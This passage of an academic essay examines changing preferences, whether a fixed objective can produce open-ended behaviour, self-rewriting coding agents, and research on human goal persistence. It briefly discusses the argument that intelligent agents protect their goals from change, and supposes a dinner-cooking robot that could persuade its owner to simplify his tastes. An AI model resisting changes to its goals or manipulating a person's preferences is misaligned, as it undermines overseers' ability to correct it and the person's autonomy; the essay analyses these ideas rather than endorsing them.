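In one of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She doesn't much value conformity, so police work doesn't appeal to her. But she has read research showing that police trainees come to value conformity more.

| Career | Utility to her past self | To her present self | To her future self in that career |
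| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If *w* is the weight of her future self, the police career is worth

$$2(1 - w) + 18w = 2 + 16w$$

and the conservation career is worth 6. She should join the police if *w* is more than 1/4. Equal weights would make the police career worth about 7.3. If she gave her future self a weight of only 0.2, it would be worth 5.2 and she should choose conservation.

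Pettigrew rejects a rule that would require equal weights, though they may seem the fairest. Suppose the same numbers in the table describe someone who can either reform her oppressive society or learn to love it. With equal weights, she should learn to love it, which Pettigrew finds intolerable. He suggests that people give more weight to selves whose values are closer to their present ones, and to those with whom they share more memories and beliefs.

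These weights change as a person gets older because a different self becomes the present one. A police recruit who gives her present self the most weight may prefer a future with some independence at work, then prefer one without it after a few years in the job. Joan's money pump would work on her too. Pettigrew accepts this, having argued that being vulnerable to such a pump is not a sign of irrationality.

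The calculation also needs a common scale for the different selves, because utilities have no natural unit. If the future police officer's 18 should be 9 on that scale, the career is worth only 2 + 7*w*. Aneri would then have to give her future self a weight of more than 4/7 to choose policing, so equal weights would favour conservation. Pettigrew discusses several ways of fixing the scale, but Aneri's choice can depend on which one she uses.

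Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) makes the more basic objection that Pettigrew's theory leaves the weights given to different selves almost entirely free. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to selves who share his present values, he will commit to the donation. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give her future self more weight because that self's values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but it allows so many other weightings that it gives her little guidance.

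Burri's reversal also casts doubt on the lesson of the Russian nobleman. Suppose he had despised the peasants as a young man, made his wife promise never to let him give them anything, and later grown kinder. Few people would want her to keep that promise. We may sympathize with the young socialist more because of his cause than because earlier selves have any general right to control later ones.

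### What foresight can and can't settle

Joan's tastes shift by the same amount whether she is naive or sophisticated, but her ticket changes twice if she is naive and never if she is sophisticated. Someone who saw only which ticket she held each day could easily misjudge how stable her tastes are. Foresight can therefore make an agent's behaviour steadier without making its preferences steadier. In some cases, an agent's behaviour gives no sign that its tastes are changing. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated consumers make the same plan, which a consumer with unchanging tastes could also have made.

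An agent that foresees a change in its preferences still has to decide whether to prevent it. The potential addict has a good reason to, but Aneri doesn't if she gives her future self enough weight. Pettigrew also describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less. Giang might deliberately spend more time with a light-hearted friend, expecting to pick up her attitude. All three could be equally good at predicting what they will want and acting on the prediction.

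Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is about an agent that, in Pettigrew's terms, gives its present self a weight of 1. Greater intelligence would help such an agent protect its goals, but it would equally help an agent that gives its present self less weight to find changes worth making. Neither expected utility theory nor the definition of instrumental intelligence determines the weight.

The theory also gives no way to rank final preferences by intelligence. To say that curing diseases is a more intelligent goal than counting grains of sand, we would need what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a value-based theory, in which some ends are worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants.

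## Whether one fixed objective can produce varied, open-ended behaviour

A woman who wants only to earn as much money as she can might pick grapes in September, teach skiing in January and spend April learning to repair boats. Her preferences needn't change, because the work that pays best changes with the season. Someone who read her diary without knowing what she wanted might think she couldn't settle on anything.

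A fixed objective can produce varied behaviour quite easily, but open-ended behaviour is much harder to get. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and still worth learning from. Someone who rotates through the same three jobs every year has a varied life, but it isn't open-ended, because after a while it holds no surprises.

### How a fixed objective leads to variety

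The woman's behaviour varies because her circumstances do, and because she has to pursue other goals to reach her main one. To teach skiing she needs a certificate, a room near the slopes and a way of calming frightened children. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a squirrel that acts only to keep its hunger down. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about them to prevent theft. The paper's more extreme example is a machine that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to study the tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and build a corporation.

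An agent that learns will also behave differently as it finds out more. Silver and colleagues point out that an early human born in the Arctic had to learn about polar bears and building with ice, while one born in Africa had to learn about lions and building with mud. No agent can hold all the knowledge it might need, so it has to learn what it needs in its own surroundings.

Opponents who learn can keep an agent changing its behaviour indefinitely. In rock, paper, scissors, if a player keeps winning with rock, her opponent will start to play paper. Her goal is always to win, but she has to keep changing her move, and against a good opponent she does best to choose at random. Her play keeps varying, but only among the same three moves.

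### Why exploration stops

A fixed goal can also require an agent to try things it knows nothing about. Suppose an agent has ten turns and wants as many points as possible. One option always pays 0.5. Another is unknown, and is equally likely to pay 0.9 every time or 0.1 every time. If the agent sticks to the known option, it gets 5 points. If it tries the unknown one first and then keeps whichever is better, it can expect

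$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 \times 0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 9 \times 0.5) = 4.5 + 2.3 = 6.8$$

The unknown option yields 0.5 points on average, so it is no better than the known one on a single turn. Trying it is worthwhile because the agent can use what it learns on the other nine turns. Even if the chance that it yields 0.9 were only a quarter, it could be worth trying. The first turn would then yield 0.3 on average, but the average total over ten turns would be 5.7, compared with 5 from always choosing the known option. With those odds, experimenting makes sense only if more than three turns remain.

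So an agent that wanted only points should experiment at least once. But after one turn it knows how many points each option gives, and it will choose the same one for the next nine turns. Adding more unknown options of the same kind would make little difference. An agent that has found one that gives 0.9 can't do better, so it has no reason to try another. Half of the agents that want only points would stop after the first try, and half of the rest after the second.

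Exploration starts again only if something changes, such as the payoffs or the available options. Whether a fixed goal keeps producing new behaviour therefore depends heavily on the agent's surroundings.

### Stable tastes and changing behaviour

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tried to explain a large share of human behaviour without any change in tastes. They proposed that people want goods only as a means, which they combine with time and skill to produce what they want for its own sake, such as the enjoyment of music. Someone's behaviour can then change because producing the same enjoyment now takes more or less time or money.

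Suppose the medical student who took up the cello values an hour of her time at £12. At first she gets 2 units of enjoyment from an hour of Bach, so each unit costs her £6. After some years of listening she has what Stigler and Becker call music capital, and an hour brings her 6 units at £2 each. They also count the skill that each hour adds, which lowers the cost further. She now enjoys more music for the same reason that people buy more apples when the price falls.

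Whether she also spends more time on music depends on how much more of it she wants now that each unit takes less time. If she used to want 10 units a week, she spent five hours on them. If she now wants 40, she needs nearly seven hours, and her friends will say she has become addicted to music. If she wants only 20, she needs less than three and a half hours.

Heroin works the other way, because each dose makes later doses less effective. Euphoria becomes more expensive, so the user settles for less of it, but if he will accept only slightly less, he has to take more heroin. Stigler and Becker predict that taxes and other restrictions will have little effect on how much heroin addicts use, and a larger effect on addictions like the student's.

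They explain habits by the effort of making decisions. Suppose a shopper can look for the cheapest supplier before every purchase, or look once and then keep going back to the same one while its price creeps up. If a search costs *C*, the best price is *p*, and the price rises by a fraction δ between purchases, the shopper should search again after about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

purchases. With a search cost of £5, a price of £10 and a rise of 1 per cent each time, that is ten purchases. The shopper looks like a creature of habit for nine of them and fickle at the next search, and wants the same thing throughout.

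Fashion comes closest to open-endedness. In Stigler and Becker's account, people who follow fashion have a constant desire for social distinction. But distinction is scarce, and a coat stops providing it when other people catch up. The same desire can therefore keep tailors inventing new coats for as long as people compete with one another.

Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. Its weakness is that nobody can observe music capital. If an economist can assume as much of it as the story needs, the hypothesis can fit any behaviour, as can the uncle's claim that the student had one goal all along. The predictions about taxes partly answer this objection because they could turn out to be wrong. Impatience is also a problem for the hypothesis. Stigler and Becker write that they know of no significant behaviour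 that impatience has helped to explain, but it is the usual explanation for why someone plans to cook lasagne and then buys a takeaway.

### Whether reward is enough

Silver and colleagues make a similar claim about intelligence. They propose that perception, language, social skill and other abilities can all be understood as ways of getting more reward. They argue that one simple reward is enough to produce them all, and that many different simple rewards would work, because the natural world is so complicated that an agent needs all these abilities to succeed at almost anything. The claim would be trivial if it allowed a separate reward for each ability, such as one for recognising objects and another for correct grammar.

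Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero's only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game, yet it became good at all three and found new openings. When its developers used the same method for chess, it learned a different set of skills. This is strong evidence that one fixed objective can lead to varied and inventive play. But Silver and colleagues acknowledge that Go and chess are far simpler than a natural environment such as a squirrel's forest. They call their larger claim a conjecture and don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn.

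Even if they are right about the pebble collector, it would have no reason to invent anything once it had found the best way to make pebbles. It might fill the solar system with identical quarries. Its behaviour could become monotonous even though it kept all the abilities it would need for the next difficulty.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that an agent needs several rewards, not just one. They agree that a single reward could produce learning and imitation, but argue that it could not produce the full range of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust. Silver and colleagues had suggested adding up several objectives with weights, but some reasonable choices never get the highest total, whatever the weights. Suppose one job scores 10 for pay and 0 for pleasantness, another scores 0 and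 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. With weights of one half each, the totals are 5, 5 and 4. Shifting weight from one objective to the other raises one of the first two jobs above 5 and leaves the third at 4, so no weighting picks the third job, though many people would.

An agent could pick it by maximising the lower of its two scores, which is also a single number. But if someone puts safety first and considers speed only to break ties, no single number can in general represent what they want. They can still keep the same two priorities, in the same order, for life. Vamplew and colleagues' objection is therefore to a *single* reward, and a fixed objective can have several parts. Most of the objection would not apply to Dennis's machine, which has one complex and unchanging utility function.

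Another of their arguments bears more directly on flexibility. Suppose a delivery robot records only one score that combines speed and quiet. If its owner begins to care much more about quiet, the robot has to learn its job again. A robot that had kept separate scores for speed and quiet could change its behaviour almost immediately. It therefore helps a robot to learn more than people's present priorities require if those priorities are going to change.

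Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces Silver and colleagues' hypothesis to *Homo economicus*, the economist's imaginary person who always maximises, and to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by rewards and punishments. The hypothesis does closely resemble Stigler and Becker's view. But a hypothesis can be true even if it derives from doubtful ideas, and Silver and colleagues point out that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build and use internal models.

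### Agents that want to know

If an agent stops exploring once exploration has served its goal, a designer could make exploration itself the goal. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, without a teacher or rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this agent can devote itself to exploring. It does not have to weigh the value of learning something against the rewards it could be earning, as an ordinary agent does.

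The behaviour of a knowledge-seeking agent depends greatly on how its designer defines knowledge. One version seeks out whatever it finds hardest to predict. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid with one square that produces random symbols. Two agents of this sort stopped beside the square and watched it forever, since nothing else in the grid was as unpredictable. A third agent, which valued only what changed its beliefs about the world, ignored the square because watching it taught the agent nothing. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent of this third kind does not mistake noise for information and avoids traps it could never escape.

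Even the better agent may run out of things to learn. Let *w*(ν) be the probability that it gives at the start to each possible world ν. Its total uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy of these probabilities, and the information it can expect to gain over its whole life is no greater:

$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}[\text{information gained at step } t] \;\le\; -\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)$$

If an agent starts with eight equally likely worlds, it can gain at most 3 bits of information about which one it is in. Three experiments that each rule out half of the remaining worlds will identify the true one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) use this limit to prove that certain agents explore less and less over time.

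The real world may contain so much information that no agent would ever run out of things to learn. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the "curse of curiosity", because the agent could spend its life collecting useless facts. For example, it could learn the position of every grain of sand on Boracay, then start again after a storm moved them. A fixed desire for knowledge can therefore keep an agent learning all its life, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone else will find the results interesting.

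### Agents that learn what someone else wants

A designer could instead give an agent the fixed goal of doing what some person values, and leave it to find out what that is. The agent considers many possible utility functions *u*. After history *h*, it gives each one a probability, and it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

$$\sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\; \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$$

This rule never changes, but the agent's behaviour changes whenever the probabilities do.

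Suppose a robot cooks dinner for a man who wants either fish or beans. It gets 1 point for the right dinner and 0 for the wrong one, and it loses 0.1 points if it asks him first. At first the robot has no idea which he wants, so it expects 0.5 points from guessing and 0.9 from asking, and it asks. If his taste never changes, it never needs to ask again. But if there is a 5 per cent chance each day that he switches, the robot can be 95 per cent sure of his taste one day after asking, about 90.5 per cent after two days, and about 86 per cent after three. If it considers one dinner at a time, it will ask again on the third day, and it will keep checking for as long as his taste might change.

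Here the novelty comes from the person. If he discovers Ethiopian food or takes up the trumpet, the robot will have new things to learn, and it could be about as open-ended as he is. But if its goal is to satisfy whatever he wants at the time, it could also do very well by simplifying his tastes, for example by persuading him to want beans every night. If it instead judges every future dinner by what he wants today, it has no reason to change his taste, but also no reason to keep up when his taste changes. A designer has to make the robot follow the changes the man would want it to follow, but the values that might settle which changes those are belong to him, and he is changing.

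### When aiming at the target fails

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that pursuing an objective can prevent an agent from reaching it. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To get free, you first have to push your fingers further in.

They tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary program bred new networks from the ones it selected, making small random changes as it did so. In one version, the program selected the robots that finished closest to the exit. In another, called novelty search, it ignored the exit and selected the robots that finished in places unlike those where earlier robots had finished. It measured the novelty of a finishing place *x* by its average distance from the *k* nearest finishing places of other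 robots:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Suppose *k* is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A new robot that stops at 2 metres has its two nearest neighbours 0 and 1 metres away, so it scores 0.5. One that stops at 8 metres scores 5.5, and the program will breed from it. A third version of the program selected robots at random.

| How the program selected robots | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved | Harder maze with two outer walls removed |
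| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tested |

The harder maze had dead ends near the exit. Robots that entered them scored well for closeness, so the program kept breeding robots that got stuck. The correct route first led away from the exit, and the program discarded any robot that took it. Under novelty search, robots reached the dead ends early on, and after that only robots that went somewhere else counted as new. Novelty search also solved the easier maze about three times as fast. When Lehman and Stanley used the two methods to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected by distance.

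Removing the maze's outer walls made novelty search almost useless. The robots could wander into empty space, where every direction led somewhere new but nothing they learned helped them in the maze. This result shows why Lehman and Stanley do not claim that novelty search is better in general.

One reply is that novelty search has a fixed objective too. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and the formula for ρ stays the same throughout the search. The same formula rewards different behaviour over time because the list of places where robots have already been changes. The experiment is therefore evidence against objectives that measure closeness to a distant target, but not against fixed objectives in general.

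Another reply is that the selection program was short-sighted because it treated closeness to the exit as progress, which someone who understood mazes would not do. A person pushes inwards on a finger trap in order to get out, and a planner who wanted to leave the maze could decide to explore it for the same reason. Lehman and Stanley themselves used novelty search as a means of solving the maze. Their robots resemble Singh and colleagues' forgetful bird, which caught more worms when it cared more about novelty.

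But this second reply requires a lot of the planner. Lehman and Stanley argue that nobody can tell in advance which steps will lead to an ambitious goal. An agent that knows this has a good reason to collect new things without asking what each is for. It could do so in pursuit of one final goal, but that goal would give it very little guidance from day to day.

### What counts as open-ended

Novelty search in a maze could go on forever, since a robot can always stop in a place slightly different from every earlier stopping place. Lehman and Stanley admit that this would impress nobody. A useful definition of open-endedness has to exclude this kind of novelty. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) propose a definition that depends on an observer.

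A system produces a series of artefacts, which could be aircraft designs, theorems or ways of playing a game. The observer studies the first *t* of them and tries to predict a later one, number *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be how wrong the prediction is. The series is novel if, for any *t* and *T*, there is always some later artefact *T′* that the observer would predict even less well from what they have seen so far:

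$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

The series is learnable if studying more of it always helps, so that an observer who has seen *t′* artefacts predicts number *T* better than one who has seen fewer:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)] \quad \text{for } t < t' < T$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if the series of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. A television showing random static isn't novel for long, because once you have learned that it is static, nothing more surprises you. If the television keeps switching to unrelated channels, you keep being surprised but can't learn to predict what comes next. Whether a series meets both conditions depends on what the observer knows and can learn. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of new aircraft designs, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and an alien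 who already knew all about aircraft would find nothing new in them.

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness doesn't mention the system's objective, so we can look at examples to see whether a fixed objective can produce open-ended behaviour. *Hyperagents* (2026) instead describes open-endedness as discovery "without a fixed objective or predefined end", which rules this out by definition.

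One of their examples is AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero. During training, it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. People could also improve by learning from it. Its objective was always to win at Go, so a fixed objective can be enough to produce open-ended behaviour, at least for human observers and within one game. The objective kept getting harder to achieve because AlphaGo played against a copy of itself, which improved as it did. There must still be a limit, because Go has a finite number of positions and a perfect player would have nothing left to discover.

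The other examples reached their limits sooner. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variations, began to level off in new abilities after about a month of training, even though a program kept choosing the variations from which the agent could learn most. POET evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that have to cross them, and moves agents between courses because what an agent learns on an easy course may help it on a hard one. It will stop producing anything new once its agents can cross every kind of terrain its code can describe. Hughes and colleagues attribute these limits mainly to how rich the world is, and AdA's also to the size of the agent, rather than to the fixed objective.

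Competition doesn't always prevent stagnation either. Lehman and Stanley review experiments in which two evolving populations competed. In some, both populations stopped improving while they were still mediocre. In others, they cycled through the same strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors, or one got so far ahead that competing no longer helped either improve.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

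Some recent programs can change much more than their behaviour. They descend from the Gödel machine, an agent that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change was beneficial. *Hyperagents* describes this as impractical because such proofs are too hard to find. The newer systems make a change and then test it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describe several of these systems, all built to write software.

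| System | What it rewrites | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SICA | Its own code | The benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, that measure improvement |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of each new agent, which descends from one in an archive | The coding tests, and the practice of keeping an archive and breeding from it |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same | The aim of finding agents whose descendants will do well |
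| Live-SWE-Agent | Its own tools, while it works | The software problem it has to solve |

The archive serves the same purpose as novelty search's record of earlier robots. A program that kept only its best agent could get stuck, as the robots did in the dead ends. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead grows a branching family of different agents and can return to any of them. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that the highest-scoring agent is not always the best one to develop further, so its system estimates how good an agent's descendants will be. *Mendel Gödel Machine* adds a way to learn from the archive by comparing records of what different agents did.

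In each case, someone outside the agent sets the test for improvement, and the agent can change how it works but not the test. Agents have still invented a great deal under this constraint, and it may have helped. *Hyperagents* notes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing its own code, so a coding test rewards progress that leads to more progress. An agent that got better at writing poetry might not get better at rewriting itself. Once an agent reaches a benchmark's top score, however, the benchmark can't measure further improvement, and someone has to set a harder one.

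Alternatively, the system can set its own tasks. Hughes and colleagues discuss programs that keep adjusting tasks so that they stay difficult but possible, and others that use a language model to judge which tasks would interest people. The tasks then change, but the rule for choosing them stays fixed. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system towards a chosen objective while keeping it open-ended. The system stops surprising us if the objective is too specific, but with one that is too vague it may end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins.

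### What evolution shows

Natural evolution has continued for several billion years and has produced bats, orchids and human music. If it has a single objective, it would be the strongest example of one objective producing varied, open-ended results. Vamplew and colleagues say that its single objective is reproductive fitness, and Silver and colleagues suggest that we can regard reproductive success as a reward that drove the emergence of intelligence.

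Reproductive success stays the same in name, but how to achieve it depends on the climate, the food and the other creatures. When one species changes, others face a new problem. An animal that finds a new way to live also escapes its competitors, and in some species mates prefer unusual partners. Lehman and Stanley suggest that evolution finds many different ways to reproduce. In their view, a creature only has to meet this minimum requirement, and strong selection can hold back innovation by removing every variation that isn't immediately useful. They draw on biologists who think that complexity has grown mostly by accident, a view they acknowledge is controversial.

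Selection for reproduction does not always keep producing novelty. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, small programs competed to copy themselves. Parasites appeared, and then programs that were immune to them. In a later simulation called PolyWorld, simple creatures that had only to survive began to flock and forage. New developments eventually slowed down in both. The selection criterion was much the same as in nature, so they probably slowed down because there was less to adapt to than in nature.

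Evolution is therefore good evidence that *selection by one criterion* can lead to enormous variety. It is much weaker evidence about an agent with one goal, because the creatures that evolved don't have reproduction as their goal. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals want food, water, company and sex, and can want these things without any idea of reproducing. Reproduction usually follows when an animal satisfies enough of its wants. Even a single need can involve several signals. The taste of salt, sensations from the gut and the concentration of the blood all affect how much an animal wants salt.

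A man who wanted only to have as many descendants as possible would make friends, eat well and play the guitar only if these things led to children, and he might spend most of his free time donating sperm. Most people don't live this way. They use contraception without feeling that they have failed at anything, and some of them write string quartets. Much of the variety in human life exists because people do not derive what they want from reproductive success, the criterion that shaped them.

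The variety in nature is also spread across millions of species, most of which have done much the same thing for thousands of generations, so no single creature had to keep inventing new behaviour. Evolution doesn't plan, so it can't choose subgoals or decide to explore, as an agent with a fixed goal would have to. Such an agent might still be as inventive as evolution, but it would have to rely on the methods of AlphaGo and the knowledge-seeking agents, which evolution doesn't use.

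The same caution applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine. It uses coding tests to select which agents have descendants, but a high score doesn't show what goal an agent has, or whether it has one.

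## When people and animals keep or drop their goals

People, mice and worms differ enormously in intelligence, and people also differ from one another. If intelligence affected how stable goals are, we might expect to see this in how people and animals behave. But in the laboratory, psychologists can only watch people drop goals that are small enough to take up there. Most of their evidence is therefore about intermediate goals, or comes from questionnaires in which people describe themselves.

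### A fishing game

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, used a computer game to study persistence. Players filled nets with seafood. On each turn the game offered some crab, some octopus and some fish, and the player took one of the three. A net could hold only one kind, so a player who switched from crab to fish had to throw the crab away. Players earned 25 pence for each full net and had a fixed number of turns, so they did best by filling each net quickly.

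Suppose a player's net holds 40 and already contains 24 crab. If the crab supply has fallen to 2 per turn, she needs eight more turns to fill it. If fish are coming in at 10 per turn, she could fill an empty net in four turns, so she should throw away her crab and switch to fish. In the actual game, the offers drifted from turn to turn, and on any turn each had a 10 per cent chance of jumping up and a 10 per cent chance of dropping sharply, so a good player also had to guess what would happen next.

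Thirty healthy people played 300 turns in a brain scanner and another 100 outside it. The model that best matched their choices simulates many possible futures and picks whichever catch would fill the net soonest on average. But the players stuck with their current catch longer than the model would have. Their extra reluctance to switch grew as the net filled, even though the model already accounts for how full the net is.

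Players' attention narrowed too. Outside the scanner, pictures of the three creatures appeared for half a second before each choice, and players had to click where each one had been. They knew their clicks would not affect the offers, but they remembered the position of the creature they were collecting more accurately than the other two. Players with a larger memory advantage for that creature also tended to persist more, with a correlation of 0.50. As a net filled up, good offers of other creatures lost more of their influence on players' choices than a collapse in the supply of the creature they were collecting did. This fits the idea that people who have committed to a goal are less likely to notice alternatives.

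In the scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low at the front of the brain near the midline, tracked progress towards a full net even between choices. It did so more strongly in players who persisted more. A scan can't show whether the region causes persistence, so Holton and colleagues recruited 26 patients with damage in various parts of the brain. One failed the comprehension questions and two could not complete the task, leaving 23 to compare with 27 healthy people of about the same age.

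The vmPFC was the only region where damage was associated with weaker persistence. Five patients, a very small sample, had damage there, and on average they filled a net in 0.76 fewer turns than the other patients. They also took 0.32 fewer turns than the healthy players, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. *Patients with prefrontal damage less susceptible to sunk cost biases*, a summary for general readers, overstates this result by saying that they did better than healthy people. The patients' choices were no more random than anyone else's, so they do not seem to have gained by switching at random.

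### Why a better score is not greater intelligence

Nearly everyone persists too long in this game, so anything that makes players slightly less persistent will probably improve their scores. Suppose most players switch only if it will save them at least three turns, and brain damage lowers that threshold to one. Players with the damage would then score higher. In a game where most people gave up too early, the same change would lower their scores.

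The game also leaves out most of what makes commitment useful in daily life, where it saves mental effort, protects people from temptation and motivates them when the real reward is distant. Players had no plans with other people that depended on their completing a particular goal. Holton and colleagues expect that concentrating on one goal is usually an advantage outside the laboratory.

The same kind of damage can make people worse at other tasks. Holton (2024), in *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit*, gave two planning tasks to patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC. They did as well as other people on the simpler task but worse at a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They could still look ahead and recognise a good position fairly well, but they were more likely to overlook something important on the board. Selective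 attention may therefore keep healthy players collecting crab for too long but also help them notice a threatening row in the board game.

Researchers have also found that people with damage in this region make less consistent choices between goods. The damage would seem to increase intelligence if we judged it by the fishing game, but reduce it if we judged it by the board game.

The fishing game also didn't require anyone to change a final goal. Players who switched from crab to fish presumably wanted full nets, and the money they earned for them, as much as before. The experiment is good evidence about how people hold on to intermediate goals, but it can't show whether they would hold on to their final goals in the same way.

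### Letting go and starting again

Wrosch and colleagues (2003), in *Adaptive self-regulation of unattainable goals*, asked groups including students, older adults and parents of children with cancer how readily they could give up important goals they couldn't reach and take up new ones. They found that both abilities can be associated with greater well-being, and that the effect of one can depend on the other.

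*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model* (Riddell et al., 2025) combines 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. It distinguishes disengagement (letting go of a goal) from reengagement (taking up a new or modified one). It also covers flexibility, a general readiness to adjust one's goals to circumstances. The table gives average correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.

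| | Well-being | Distress, such as depression or anxiety | Progress with goals | Physical and social functioning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | No clear link | −0.12 | −0.13 | No clear link |
| Reengagement | 0.26 | −0.21 | No clear link | No clear link |
| Flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

People who let go of goals tended to be less distressed but no happier. Those who found something else to pursue tended to be less distressed and happier. Letting go of goals also had a correlation of 0.16 with a separate measure of physical and social impairment, which includes burnout. But people may give up goals because they are ill, and the link did not appear in the studies that followed people over time or ran experiments.

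Riddell and colleagues also found that people were more likely to disengage from a goal if they had received negative feedback about whether it suited them, with a correlation of 0.45, though this figure comes from only three studies. People were also more likely to disengage during what psychologists call an action crisis (0.36), when setbacks accumulate and a person starts to weigh whether to continue. Optimism correlated with reengagement (0.41) and more strongly with flexibility (0.58).

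Earlier meta-analyses had found a similar order for well-being:

| What researchers measured | Correlation with well-being | Share of the differences in well-being it could account for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | 0.08 | Under 1 per cent |
| Reengagement | 0.19 | About 4 per cent |
| Accommodative coping | 0.32 | About 10 per cent |

Accommodative coping means responding to an obstacle by changing what one wants or expects. It is broader than giving up a particular goal. Someone who can no longer run might take up swimming, lower her standards or decide that fitness matters less to her than it did. Judging by the figures, giving up a goal does little good by itself, and people do better if they can find something else worth doing.

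Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Results varied greatly between studies, and there were signs of publication bias. Only about 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran experiments. The rest questioned people once, so they can't show whether finding new goals makes people more cheerful or cheerfulness helps them find new goals. People may also misjudge how easily they find new goals, and most of the evidence on disengagement and reengagement comes from one questionnaire.

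Even perfect evidence of this kind would be about well-being rather than intelligence. People may be content because they give up anything difficult, or miserable for the ten years it takes them to finish a mathematical proof. The review sorted the possible causes of goal adjustment into control over one's life, features of the goal, mood, circumstances and personality, none of which is a measure of intelligence.

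These studies also mix several kinds of goal change. Riddell and colleagues use "reengagement" to cover a new route to the same broader goal, a smaller version of the old goal, or a new broader goal. They point out that a man who stops looking for a partner and works on improving himself may not have given up on finding one, even years later. The medical student who took up the cello could give the same answers on a questionnaire whether music was her new final goal or a better way to reach her old one.

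### Test scores and consistent choices

Researchers have studied more directly whether people who do well on reasoning tests also make more consistent choices. Economists have a strict test of consistency. Suppose a woman spends £12 on fruit on each of two days.

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What she buys | What the other day's basket would have cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
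| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples and 5 oranges | £9 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 5 apples and 2 oranges | £9 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and had £3 left for more fruit, so each day she seems to prefer the basket she chose. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no single ranking of baskets can explain both choices.

The critical cost efficiency index, a common measure of consistency, shows how far we would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove the contradictions. If the woman had had only £9 each day, neither choice would show a strict preference between the baskets, so she scores 9/12, or 0.75. Someone whose choices all fit one ranking scores 1.

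In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts. The price of a point in each account changed from round to round, and each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out. The average score was 0.881. People with more education and higher incomes scored higher, and older people scored lower.

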